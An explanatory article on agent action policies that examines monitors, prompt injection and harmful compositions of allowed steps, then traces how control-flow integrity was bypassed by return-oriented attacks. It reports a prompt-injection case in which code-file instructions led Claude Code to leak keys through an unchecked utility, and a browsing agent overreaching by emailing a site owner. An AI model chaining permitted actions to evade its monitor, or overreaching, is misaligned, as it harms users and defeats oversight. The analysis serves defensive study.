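# How fine-grained AI agent permissions must be to stop harmful combinations of allowed actions

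## What an action policy distinguishes, and how allowed steps combine

An AI agent consists of a large language model and a set of tools, which are functions that fetch information (such as reading an email) or change something (such as making a bank transfer). A control program called the harness runs them in a loop. It gives the model the user's request and a record of everything so far, executes the tool call the model returns, and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete. A run is the sequence of actions and results in one execution of this loop from start to finish.

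An agent's action policy is the set of rules its deployers write about which actions it may take on real accounts and files. Many of these rules cover one action at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from combining allowed actions. For example, an assistant that may open the salary file and may email customers has both permissions it needs to email the salary file to a customer, though neither step looks wrong in isolation. Composition is the combining of allowed steps into a result that isn't apparent from any single step. Attackers exploit a similar weakness in ordinary software when they build an attack from fragments of a program's own legitimate code. The question for agents is how many distinctions between actions a policy must make to prevent such combinations, and how much each added distinction increases blocked work, prompts to the user and the labour of writing rules.

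### Monitors, least privilege and prompt injection

A monitor between the model and the tools applies the action policy. It checks each proposed call against the policy before the call runs, then allows or refuses it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and elsewhere, argues that a monitor gives real protection only if every request passes through it (complete mediation) and the model cannot alter the monitor or its rules. The paper treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, so that the protection holds even when the model misbehaves.

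The usual guide to what a policy should permit is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. It says that each user or program should have only the access its task requires, but not how to describe that access. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), pointed out that a richer description of "minimum access" distinguishes more precisely between actions that should be allowed and those that should not, and that the traditional vocabulary of operating systems is so coarse that policies written in it have to be approximate. The minimum access for a general-purpose agent also changes from one request to the next. For example, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sapien* that an agent needs a payment tool when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

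The main threat to an agent that reads outside material is prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and have no built-in way to separate them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an attacker who lacks them can exploit by steering it into making requests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test set for such attacks. It combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat accounts with injected attacks to produce 629 security cases. An agent's utility under a given policy is the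 share of legitimate tasks it completes.

Developers have made their best models much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, later gave success rates against Claude Opus 5 of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. The average model does worse. Across the model families in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, a judging model counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised. These tests used different attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but even a low success rate is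 enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

A run can also go wrong without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for, and a monitor can block it on the same grounds as an injected action.

### Granularity as a partition

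Granularity is the number of differences between actions or situations that a policy can take into account. A situation here means a proposed call together with everything that led up to it. The facts a policy uses partition all possible situations into groups, with each situation in exactly one group. Two situations that agree on every one of those facts fall into the same group and get the same answer. A coarse policy has a few large groups, and adding a fact splits some of them.

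Splitting a group need not make a policy less accurate, since its author can give both halves the old answer. A policy can be exact only if no group mixes acceptable situations with unacceptable ones. If a group is mixed, permitting it lets harm through, and refusing it produces false alarms, meaning harmless actions or runs that the monitor blocks or flags.

A policy can distinguish actions by five kinds of fact. An example from Tiffany and colleagues illustrates several of them. A user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A policy that depends only on the tool would permit two tools, one to list transactions and one to send money. This would keep the agent from using email, but would let it pay any amount to any account. The policy can also depend on a call's arguments, here the recipient and the amount. However, the author of the rules cannot specify these in advance,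 because the right values are known only once the agent reads the transaction history. The policy therefore has to depend on earlier steps. The agent must list the transactions first, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appeared in the list.

The fourth kind of fact is where data came from. Two payments may go to the same account, but with one account number taken from the bank's own records and the other from a stranger's email. The last kind is what happened in other runs, which matters for some privacy rules because no single run shows the violation.

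A per-call policy evaluates each call based only on the tool's name and arguments, while a stateful policy also takes into account earlier steps of the same run. The user's request usually enters through a task-specific policy, which the operator or a second model writes for that request and drops when the task ends. A task-specific policy may be per-call or stateful.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegation, the session so far and the evidence of where its content came from. They list limits on what many permitted actions may add up to (bounds on aggregation) among the main gaps in existing systems. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global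 Deny*, rank monitors in eight levels, starting with a black box. Higher levels add the user's intent, labels on data, the history of that data and the state of consent, and the top level can compare separate runs. Each level has strictly more information than the one below, so it can make every distinction the lower levels can, and some more.

### Four tools and 64 sequences

A small example shows how much difference one extra distinction makes. Suppose an agent has four tools: read private, read public, send inside and send outside. The policy allows all four, and every run has three steps, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible runs. A run is harmful if the agent reads private data and later sends something outside.

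The two steps can occupy three pairs of positions (first and second, first and third, or second and third), and the remaining step can be any of the four tools, for a total of 12. That total counts private–private–outside and private–outside–outside twice each, so 10 runs are harmful and the other 54 are harmless.

A policy that depends only on the tool's name has four groups of situations, one per tool, so its author can only choose which tools to keep. If the policy keeps both "read private" and "send outside", all 10 harmful runs remain possible. Removing "send outside" stops them and leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs, all harmless. But it also blocks the other 27 harmless runs, including every run in which the agent reads a public page and sends it to a customer. Removing "read private" instead also stops all 10 harmful runs and blocks 27 harmless ones.

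Now let the monitor store a single bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads private data. The policy refuses "send outside" when the bit is 1 and permits everything else. The bit splits each of the four groups in two, and the monitor refuses calls in only one of the resulting eight.

| Policy | Harmful runs it admits (of 10) | Harmless runs it admits (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all four tools | 10 | 54 |
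| Remove "send outside" | 0 | 27 |
| Remove "read private" | 0 | 27 |
| Allow all four, with one stored bit | 0 | 54 |

The gap widens as runs get longer. Of the runs with *n* steps, 3ⁿ contain no private read, and all of these are harmless. In a harmless run that does contain one, the first private read can be at any of *n* positions. Each step before it has three options (anything except a private read), and each step after it has three (anything except an outside send), which gives *n* × 3ⁿ⁻¹ more harmless runs. Removing "send outside" keeps 3ⁿ of all the harmless runs, a share of 3/(*n* + 3). That share is half at three steps and about 23% (59,049 of 255,879) at ten, while the stored bit still admits every harmless run and no harmful one.

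Real agents do not pick tools at random, so these shares do not predict how much work would be lost. If an agent never has to write to outsiders, it loses nothing when its operator removes that tool, and the coarse policy is better because it is simpler. The bit also fits this example perfectly because harm is defined only by the order of actions. The same bit would stop an agent from sending a private tax file to an accountant, even when the user wants it sent.

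The count also assumes that the monitor recognises every send. Schneider gave this warning about an almost identical policy, "No Send after FileRead", which he drew as a two-state automaton. A program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works as intended only if the definition of "send" covers them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case where the definition was incomplete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let one common network utility run without it. Instructions in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that utility. Because the policy grouped the utility with harmless commands, a stored bit would not have prevented the leak.

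### What a monitor can enforce

The one-bit example belongs to a class of monitors that observe the steps of one run and can only stop the run before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it might have done under other circumstances. Schneider's main result is that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations always show within a finite number of steps.

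The monitor can judge a run only by what happens in that run. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must also reject every continuation, because the run might end there and the monitor cannot wait for a later step to make the run acceptable. And if it rejects a run at all, it does so after finitely many steps. So if Γ is the set of permitted runs and σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of a run σ, then for any σ outside Γ there is a step *i* such that every run that begins with σ[..*i*] is also outside Γ.

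"No outside send after a private read" meets this condition, since the violation is complete at the moment of the send, but a requirement that something good eventually happen does not. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can then block everything the seller does except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting. Tiffany and colleagues accept the same limit for their own monitor, which has no forbidden call to refuse when injected text persuades an agent to abandon its task. Agent monitors often return a refusal and let the agent try something else, but this makes little difference. Schneider found that monitors that may either notify a program or halt it enforce no more than monitors that only halt.

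The converse is false, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by any such monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected in finite time, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing.

An operator of the four tools usually wants outgoing messages not to depend on private data. A monitor cannot enforce this directly, because it is not a property of single runs. Detecting the dependence requires comparing what the agent sent with what it would have sent had the data been different. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they cannot enforce. The stored bit does this by blocking every outside message after a private read, even a message with nothing private in it. Such over-strictness never breaks a safety property, as Schneider noted, and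 its extreme is a policy that permits no runs. A coarse policy can therefore always be made secure, and its only drawback is the work it prevents.

### Secure parts and insecure wholes

Two monitors of Schneider's kind, run side by side, enforce both policies. But combining per-call monitors only produces another per-call monitor, so adding more of them cannot supply the missing bit.

McCullough (1988) observed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that a security property can hold for each part of a system but not for the parts together, which is now a standard observation. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), including McCullough, give an example in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report for the US Air Force. Each of two systems receives and sends secret messages, and after a public stop signal it announces whether the number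 of secret messages before the signal was odd or even. Neither announcement on its own reveals anything about the secret messages that came in, because each system also sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable moments, and one more of those would always switch the count between odd and even.

Each system is secure on its own, but the two leak information when they are connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends and a single stop signal ends both counts. Every message between them is then counted in both totals, so the two announcements must agree if no secret message arrives from outside. Anyone who hears one "odd" and one "even" can infer that a secret message came in.

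Brackin and colleagues' remedy is a stronger requirement called restrictiveness, which forbids a secret input from changing any part of a system's state that affects its later public behaviour. Systems that meet this requirement still meet it once connected. Practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce a weaker condition. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each satisfy that condition and yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

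McCullough studied connected systems, whereas an agent performs a sequence of actions, so the old results do not apply exactly. Pandey and colleagues adapt the idea by defining a failure as a run, or a pair of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the actions together violate what the user authorised. In their tests, a live agent built on an open-weights model went beyond the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs through steps that each passed the check. A guard that judged only whether actions fitted the user's intent did not measurably reduce the number of failures, while a guard that took the combination of steps into account reduced it to zero.

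## Coarse control-flow integrity and why it failed

Ordinary software has a longer record than AI agents on how finely a policy must distinguish between steps, because attackers have been building harmful sequences out of programs' own code since the 1990s. Control-flow integrity (CFI) defends against such attacks by letting a program jump only to destinations a policy permits. Its first full description dates from 2005. In 2013 two teams published more practical versions that treated many destinations as the same, and in 2014 two other teams showed that attackers could still attack programs while obeying the looser rules.

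### Jumps, calls and returns

A processor executes instructions in order until one of them sends it somewhere else. A jump sends it to another address. A call does the same but first saves the address of the instruction after the call, and a return later reads that address and sends the processor there.

A jump or call is direct when its destination is a constant in the code, and indirect when the program computes the destination while running. A call is indirect, for instance, when a function calls another function it received as an argument, or when a C++ program calls a method whose version depends on the object (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016, *Control-Flow Integrity*, a survey of CFI designs). Every return is also indirect, because the program reads the return address from the stack, an area of ordinary memory that also holds functions' local variables. Compilers pair each return with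 a call, but the hardware usually does not enforce the pairing.

This matters most in C and C++, where a programming mistake can let outside input overwrite memory. In a buffer overflow, the classic case, an input too long for its space overwrites a saved return address. When the function finishes, the program jumps to the address the input put there. An attacker can't redirect direct jumps this way as long as the code itself is read-only.

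### From injected code to reused code

Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues write in *Return-Oriented Programming* that an attacker must divert the program from its normal course and give it something harmful to run instead. The second task was once easy, because the attacker could put machine code in the input and point the return address at it. Defenders responded with a rule that memory may be writable or executable but never both. Input lands in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. Intel and AMD changed their processors to support the rule, and Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and OpenBSD adopted it.

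Attackers turned to the code already there, which has to be executable. A researcher known as Solar Designer suggested this in 1997. Attackers usually targeted the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads and which contains functions that make requests to the operating system. An attacker could call several of these functions in a row by arranging values on the stack.

Defenders knew about such attacks when they adopted the memory rule. Roemer and colleagues guess that they may have gone ahead because the known attacks ran in a straight line, without branches, or because removing certain functions from the library seemed a possible way to weaken attackers. The coarse policy in the four-tool example applies the same remedy by removing "send outside" and leaving everything else alone.

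Shacham, one of the paper's four authors, showed in 2007 that removing functions would not be enough. His method, return-oriented programming, can work without calling any functions. It uses gadgets, fragments of legitimate code that an attacker reuses in an attack. A typical gadget is a few instructions long and ends in a return. The attacker fills the stack with the addresses of gadgets, and each return sends the processor to the next one, so the list works as a program with the gadgets as its instructions. One gadget might load a number from memory, and another might choose between two ways to continue.

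Roemer and colleagues used code from the standard C library to build a Turing-complete set of gadgets, one that can express any computation, on each of two very different processors, Intel's x86 and Sun's SPARC. The x86 is especially easy to attack this way because its instructions vary in length and can start at any byte, so a jump into the middle of one instruction can produce another that no programmer wrote.

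According to Roemer and colleagues, full computing power (Turing-completeness) adds little to an attack on most systems. The attacker needs reused code only for a short first stage, which switches off the memory protection and then runs injected code as before. Turing-completeness matters where nobody can switch the protection off, and they give a voting machine and the iPhone as examples. Their finding still refutes the assumption behind the memory rule. Every instruction in a return-oriented attack comes from memory that the rule marks as safe to run, and the harm comes from the order in which the instructions run.

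### The design of 2005

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005), published two years before Shacham's paper, proposed a policy to restrict that order. The policy requires a program's execution to follow a path through its control-flow graph, which somebody must draw up before the program runs. Each node of the graph is a block of code that runs from start to end without branching, and each edge is an allowed transfer from one block to another. Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can rewrite all of the program's data memory at any moment but cannot change its code or the few processor registers that the checks rely on.

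Enforcement starts with an analysis of the program, which produces the graph. A tool then writes a label, a distinctive bit pattern, at every place an indirect transfer may reach, and inserts a check before each indirect jump, call and return. The check reads the label at the destination and stops the program if the label is wrong. Direct jumps need no check at run time because their destinations never change.

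Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a function that sorts two lists, one upwards and one downwards. It calls the same sorting routine twice, passing "less than" as the comparison function for the first list and "greater than" for the second. The routine calls whichever function it received, so this call is indirect. Both comparison functions carry the label 17, and the routine checks for 17 before calling. When a comparison finishes, it must return to a place labelled 23 inside the routine. The routine itself must return to a place labelled 55, and there is one after each of the two original calls. An attacker who overwrites the pointer to the comparison function can therefore swap "less than" for "greater than", but can't redirect the call to code that lacks the label 17.

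The labels group destinations the way an action policy groups situations, and the check treats all destinations with the same label alike. Ideally, two destinations share a label only if exactly the same jumps may reach both, but in real programs the destinations allowed for different jumps can partly overlap. Suppose one call may go only to function A, while another may go to A or B. If A and B share a label, the first call can also reach B. Abadi and colleagues considered giving some destinations more than one label or making separate copies of the code, but they thought it was often satisfactory to accept the extra jump. They wrote that even a single label for everything, or one label for function starts and another for places after calls, would give significant guarantees. Their own implementation already let an indirect call go to any function whose address the program used.

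The sorting routine should return to the place that made the most recent call. Both possible places are marked 55, and a fixed graph doesn't record which call came last, so labels can't determine the right one. Abadi and colleagues therefore added a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses, so that each return goes to the call it belongs to. The labels alone made a set of standard benchmark programs 16% slower on average, and the version with a shadow stack made them 21% slower.

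The early tests went well. Abadi and colleagues reviewed well-known attacks by hand and judged that CFI would have stopped all of them except the Nimda worm and a few like it, which made a program launch something dangerous without any forbidden jump. They also ran an extended suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests, and no attack succeeded. For one vulnerable function, they noted that even a coarse graph was enough, because the attack began with a jump into the middle of another function.

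We can learn little about coarse labels from these results, though. The attacks were older than the defence, so the people who wrote them had no reason to make them follow the control-flow graph. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged the general problem that real attacks depend on small details of a system, and that a trivial change to those details can stop an attack without making the system more secure.

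### Why the practical versions merged labels

The 2005 method requires identifying every legitimate transfer, which is hard for much commercial software because vendors usually do not supply source code or debugging information. The analysis has to work from the finished machine code. If it misses a legitimate transfer, the program can crash even though nobody attacked it, as *Out Of Control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) describes. For example, if the program sometimes passes a third comparison function to the sorting routine and the analysis misses it, the check before the call fails and the program stops.

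Merging labels makes such mistakes much less likely. If all function starts share one label, the analysis only has to identify which places in the code are functions that may be called indirectly, without working out which code may call each one.

Merging labels also saves time, because a call with many legitimate destinations then needs only one comparison instead of one for each label. Göktaş and colleagues reported that earlier versions of CFI slowed programs by up to 25% or even 50%, and that this slowdown and the need for source code or debugging information had kept CFI out of practical use.

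Shared libraries added another difficulty, because many programs use the same copy of the standard C library and its developers cannot list every place that will call it. The complete control-flow graph may not exist until a program has loaded all its libraries. Burow and colleagues list separate compilation and dynamic linking among the problems that CFI designs should address but do not always handle. If every place after a call has the same label, a library and a program can work together even if their developers never compared graphs.

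Zhang and Sekar (2013) went furthest in this direction in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf). Their system, bin-CFI, protected Linux programs without source code, debugging data or relocation information (the notes in a program file that show which values are addresses). They tested it on more than 300 megabytes of programs and libraries, and describe it as the first work to apply CFI to complex shared libraries such as the standard C library on Linux. The other practical system that year was CCFIR, for Windows, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2013) presented in *Practical Control Flow Integrity & Randomization for Binary Executables*. CCFIR collects all legal destinations for indirect transfers in one section of memory, in random order, and lets those transfers go only there.

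The table follows Göktaş and colleagues' summary of the rules. An "addressable function" is one that a program or library exports for others to use, or calls through a pointer. "Sensitive functions" are those that CCFIR singles out as dangerous, such as the one that changes memory permissions.

| Version | Labels | Where a return may go | Where an indirect call may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-label CFI | 1 | After any call, or to any addressable function | The same places |
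| bin-CFI | 2 | After any call | Any addressable function |
| CCFIR | 3 | After any call, but places inside sensitive functions accept only returns from sensitive functions | Any addressable function except the sensitive ones |

In the sorting example, a comparison function could originally return to only one place. Under bin-CFI, it could return to the instruction after any call in the program or its libraries. Neither system kept a shadow stack, so neither checked that a function returned to the place it was called from.

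### Gadgets that the merged labels still permit

Göktaş and colleagues investigated whether an attack could still succeed under these rules. They looked for code that an attacker could still reach under CCFIR, the strictest version in the table.

Göktaş and colleagues found two kinds of gadget. A call-site gadget starts at the instruction after a call and runs to a return. An entry-point gadget starts at the beginning of a function and runs to an indirect call or jump. Legitimate transfers routinely land at both kinds of starting point, so the checks allow an attacker to jump there too. These gadgets tend to be longer than ordinary ones, and the extra instructions may overwrite values the attacker needs. This makes them harder to combine, but the researchers found ways to link gadgets of the same kind and to switch between the two.

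To show that the approach worked in practice, the researchers rebuilt a real attack on Internet Explorer 8 under Windows 7, based on a prize-winning entry in a 2012 hacking competition. At the start, no memory was both writable and executable, and Windows loaded code at random addresses. The rebuilt attack obeyed all of CCFIR's rules and still ran the attacker's own code. The attacker needed leaked memory addresses to find the gadgets, and the Internet Explorer flaw provided both the leak and control of a jump.

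CCFIR's special treatment of sensitive functions did not prevent this. It blocks indirect calls to them, but ordinary code also calls them directly, and CFI does not check direct calls. An attacker can return to a permitted place shortly before such a call and let the program make it. The policy thus blocked one way of calling a sensitive function but allowed a longer sequence that included a call to the same function.

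Göktaş and colleagues then counted gadgets of up to 30 instructions in six widely used Windows applications (Internet Explorer 9, Firefox, Adobe Reader, Word, Excel and PowerPoint) and the libraries they load. Excluding gadgets that contain branches, they found 295,934 call-site gadgets and 17,915 entry-point gadgets in Internet Explorer 9. Adobe Reader had the fewest call-site gadgets, about 276,000, and PowerPoint had the most, about 570,000.

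Many of these gadgets will be useless to an attacker, so the counts don't show how many attacks are possible. Göktaş and colleagues built only one attack, against Internet Explorer 8. Some valuable kinds of gadget were also scarce. The largest individual files they examined each had between 0 and 12 call-site gadgets containing a direct call to a memory-management function. They suggested that a defence might target just those gadgets. But an attacker needs only one that works, and Göktaş and colleagues found one for their Internet Explorer attack.

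### The strictest rules of five defences

In *Stitching the Gadgets*, Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) tested whether several imperfect policies together would close the gap. They used five published defences: bin-CFI, kBouncer, ROPecker, ROPGuard and EMET, a free Microsoft security tool that had adopted ideas from kBouncer and ROPGuard. The designers had argued that relaxed rules were enough to stop return-oriented programming, but Davi and colleagues found that nobody had given evidence for this.

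Bin-CFI checked every indirect transfer, while kBouncer ran its checks only when the program called a Windows system function. It then inspected the processor's record of the last 16 branches and raised an alarm if a return had gone anywhere other than right after a call, or if the program had run eight fragments in a row of fewer than 20 instructions each. The second rule was included because return-oriented attacks string together many short fragments, and it assumes that normal programs do not.

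Davi and colleagues combined the strictest setting of each rule into one policy that was always in force. Every return had to land after a call, indirect jumps and calls had to go to approved addresses, and no more than seven short fragments could run in a row. They also limited the attacker to kernel32.dll, a library of only 848 kilobytes that nearly every major Windows program loads. They still found a Turing-complete set of gadgets in it.

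Davi and colleagues then adapted two public attacks, one on Adobe Reader and one on the media player mPlayer. The originals ran 11 and 18 short fragments in a row, so the combined policy would have caught both. The adapted attack on Adobe Reader needed only 7 fragments and 52 instructions. The one on mPlayer grew to 49 fragments and 380 instructions, mainly because its input could not contain zero bytes and the attack needed extra fragments to produce them. Both attacks also used a long stretch of harmless code to reset the count of short fragments. The researchers say that finding a suitable stretch took painstaking analysis and a stroke of luck.

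Both attacks worked with EMET's detection of return-oriented programming switched on. No single program enforced the whole combined policy, so for the other rules Davi and colleagues had to argue that each step complied. They conceded that the final jump, into the injected code, might trigger bin-CFI, and described ways around this. They also assumed that the attacker could learn memory addresses. Their policy was stricter than CCFIR in that it counted short fragments, which they note would have stopped the Internet Explorer attack. It was also looser in one way, since it lacked CCFIR's rule on sensitive functions. They left that rule out because it conflicts with the way Linux programs call library functions and because Göktaş and colleagues had already shown how to get around it.

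The harmless stretch in the adapted attacks was 23 instructions long, so a limit of 30 would have made that stretch useless. Davi and colleagues tried limits of 30 and 40 on three standard benchmark programs. In each program, about 20,000 function calls came after more than ten "short" fragments in a row, with no attack in progress. Harmful and harmless runs looked the same by this measure, so no threshold could separate them well.

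Combining the rules added so little because they mostly repeated each other. Four of the five defences checked whether a return landed after a call, but none recorded which call it belonged to. KBouncer and ROPecker did take earlier steps into account, but they measured the length of code fragments, which an attacker can increase at will. A shadow stack also uses history, but it records the call each return belongs to, which distinguishes a legitimate return from a hijacked one.

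### What a 99 percent reduction leaves

Designers of CFI systems had a number that seemed to show coarse labels were nearly as good as fine ones. It is called average indirect target reduction, or AIR, and measures the average share of destinations that a policy removes. Suppose a program has *n* indirect transfers and each could reach *S* places without protection. The target set of a transfer is the set of destinations the policy permits for it. If the target sets have sizes *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, then

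AIR = 1 − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / (*n* × *S*).

On an x86 processor, *S* is the number of bytes of executable memory, because an attacker can try to jump to any of them. Göktaş and colleagues cite Zhang and Sekar's work for a reduction of more than 98%, and Burow and colleagues report claims of over 99% for CFI systems in general.

The baseline inflates every policy's score because it counts every byte as a possible target. Most bytes are neither the start of a function nor the first byte after a call, so even a policy with two labels rules out nearly all of them. If that policy already scores 98%, a perfect policy can score at most two percentage points higher.

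The share of destinations removed also makes no difference to an attacker. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program with 10 megabytes of code and an AIR of 99%. One percent of 10 million bytes is 100,000 possible destinations, and a return-oriented attack needs only a handful of gadgets among them.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rarity of those gadgets matters. Suppose an attack needs ten kinds of gadget, each found at one place in 10,000, and the policy removes places at random. Before any removal, 10 million places hold about 1,000 copies of each kind. Removing 99% of the places leaves about ten copies of each, and the chance that all ten kinds remain available is about 99.95%. Removing 99.99% leaves 1,000 places. Each kind then has less than a 10% chance of surviving, and the chance that all ten do is below one in ten billion.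 The second policy's AIR is less than one percentage point higher, but it almost always stops this attack, while the first almost never does. Real gadgets are not spread at random, and the ones that CFI leaves are longer and more awkward to use, so a real program would give different figures. Larger programs with more libraries start with more places, so removing the same percentage leaves more of them.

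Another weakness of AIR is that it is an average, so a high score can hide a few transfers that still have many permitted destinations. Take a program with 1,000 indirect transfers and 10 million bytes of code. If 990 of the transfers have one permitted destination each and the other ten have a million each, the AIR is 99.9%. An attacker who gains control of one of those ten can jump to any of a million destinations. Carlini and colleagues add that AIR counts all destinations as equally dangerous, although one just before a call that changes memory permissions is far more useful to an attacker than most others.

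Burow and colleagues abandoned the measure and compared the target sets themselves, ranked by size. They also avoided the terms "coarse" and "fine", which they considered poorly defined and inconsistently used.

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied fully precise CFI, the strictest fixed graph that breaks no legitimate run, but they first proposed a simpler test for weaker policies. The tester applies the policy to a very small program with one realistic flaw and checks whether an attack is still possible. Passing proves little, but a policy that cannot protect a tiny program will not protect a large one, which offers an attacker more code to use. They tried a typical coarse policy on a short C program with a buffer overflow and a memory leak, and it failed despite its high AIR.

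## Fine control-flow integrity and what it leaves open

Coarse labels leave attackers too much code to reuse, so an obvious remedy is a more precise control-flow graph. To find the most that precision could achieve, Carlini and colleagues defined an ideal policy called fully precise static CFI. It permits a transfer (a jump, call or return) from one place to another if and only if some benign run makes the same transfer. A benign run contains only behaviour the programmers intended. Removing any permitted transfer would therefore break a benign run.

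Carlini and colleagues know of no way to build this policy. They studied it because any attack that succeeds against it also succeeds against every other fixed policy that doesn't block legitimate runs, since they all permit at least the same transfers.

The policy is static, so the permitted set never changes during a run and the check on one transfer does not depend on earlier ones. The policy can therefore admit a run that begins like one benign run and continues like another, even if no benign run contains both parts. The composition problem thus remains even though the policy has no unnecessary permissions.

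Abadi and colleagues' sorting program shows three separate reasons CFI can fail. The ideal policy lets the program's sorting routine call only two comparison functions, "less than" and "greater than", and return only to the places right after the two calls to the routine. An attacker who can write to memory can still make the routine return to the wrong one of those places, or change the numbers in the lists. A real policy is less precise, and may also let the routine call a third function that it never calls in a benign run.

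| Cause of failure | Example in the sorting program | What the policy would need |
|---|---|---|
| Merged cases | The routine calls a function that it never calls in a benign run | A more precise graph |
| Missing history | During the first call, the routine returns to the place after the second | A record of the calls in progress |
| Unchecked data | The routine sorts numbers that an attacker has changed | A check on the data or on what may write to it |

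### Merged cases and the limits of pointer analysis

An exact graph would list, for each indirect call, exactly the functions whose addresses the pointer could hold at that moment. No algorithm can produce this list for all programs. Suppose a program sets a pointer to function B only after a computation finishes. The pointer can then hold B only if the computation ends, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

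*The Undecidability of Aliasing* (1994) gives simple proofs of Landi's related result that no algorithm can always determine whether two pointers may refer to the same memory location in a language with if statements, loops, dynamic storage and recursive data structures. C has all four features. Researchers have therefore developed many approximate methods. These trade precision against efficiency, as Hind and Pioli note in *Which Pointer Analysis Should I Use?* (2000).

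An approximation can miss real destinations or add false ones. Designers of CFI prefer methods that only add false ones, because a missed destination can crash the program. In *Control Jujutsu*, Evans, Long and colleagues (2015) measured how imprecise such a method is on four real servers. They chose Data Structure Analysis, the only public algorithm they knew of that could handle large servers while distinguishing between different calls to the same function and between the fields of a data structure.

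The Apache web server shows why both distinctions matter. Developers extend Apache by registering functions for it to call at particular moments, such as when it looks up a file. Apache keeps a separate list of functions for each moment, but all the lists are in one data structure, and the code that handles them comes from one template. An analysis that loses either distinction cannot rule out that a function registered for one moment also runs at another.

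On Apache, the algorithm lost the ability to separate the fields of a structure and to separate calls. The program contains 1,027 instructions that convert a pointer from one type of structure to another. When a conversion does not fit the layout that the algorithm expects, it treats all fields of the structure as one. When the program turns a number into a pointer, the algorithm has to assume that the pointer could lead to almost anything within reach. Apache's source code does this only three times, but the errors spread. The false destinations made functions appear to call each other in a circle, and the algorithm does not separate calls inside a circle.

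| Server | Lines of source code | Structures whose fields the algorithm merged | Functions in the largest circle of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (web) | 272,000 | 51.3% | 110 |
| Nginx (web) | 123,000 | 10.8% | 38 |
| vsftpd (file transfer) | 16,000 | 70.5% | 255 |
| BIND (domain names) | 462,000 | 41.2% | 1,023 |

Evans and colleagues then built one attack on Apache and one on Nginx, assuming an initial memory flaw. They also assumed that each server was protected by a shadow stack and a CFI policy with an unlimited number of labels, based on the algorithm's graph. In both attacks, the graph allowed an indirect call to reach a function whose legitimate purpose is to start another program, and the attacker chose which program. Nginx had by far the least merging of the four servers, but a single unnecessary destination for that call still made the attack possible.

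Few of the calls they tested were usable in this way. Apache has 172 indirect calls, and the test requests exercised 51 of them. The researchers' tool could change both the destination and the arguments of only three of these without crashing the server. In Nginx, it could do this for four of the 36 exercised calls. These are minimum figures, because the tool overlooks some opportunities and the tests covered only simple requests.

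A policy can also separate destinations by type, letting a call reach only functions that take and return the right kinds of value. This still leaves large groups, such as the 252 functions in BIND that share a type matched by three indirect calls. Strict type checks would also stop legitimate programs, because C programmers often convert function pointers from one type to another. Programmers could list the functions each call is meant to reach, but Evans and colleagues think doing so for all programs would take immense effort.

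### Missing history and the shadow stack

More precise analysis does not help with returns. A fixed policy keeps no record of the most recent call, so it must allow a function to return to every place that calls it. Carlini and colleagues describe the number of such places as immense for the standard C function that reserves memory.

A shadow stack supplies the missing information. Each time the program makes a call, the defence copies the return address to the top of a second stack, in memory that the attacker cannot change. When the function returns, the defence compares the address on the ordinary stack with the top copy, removes the copy, and stops the program if the two differ. But many versions accept a return to any call still in progress, because error handling sometimes skips several levels at once. This lets an attacker cut some functions short, but not send a return anywhere else.

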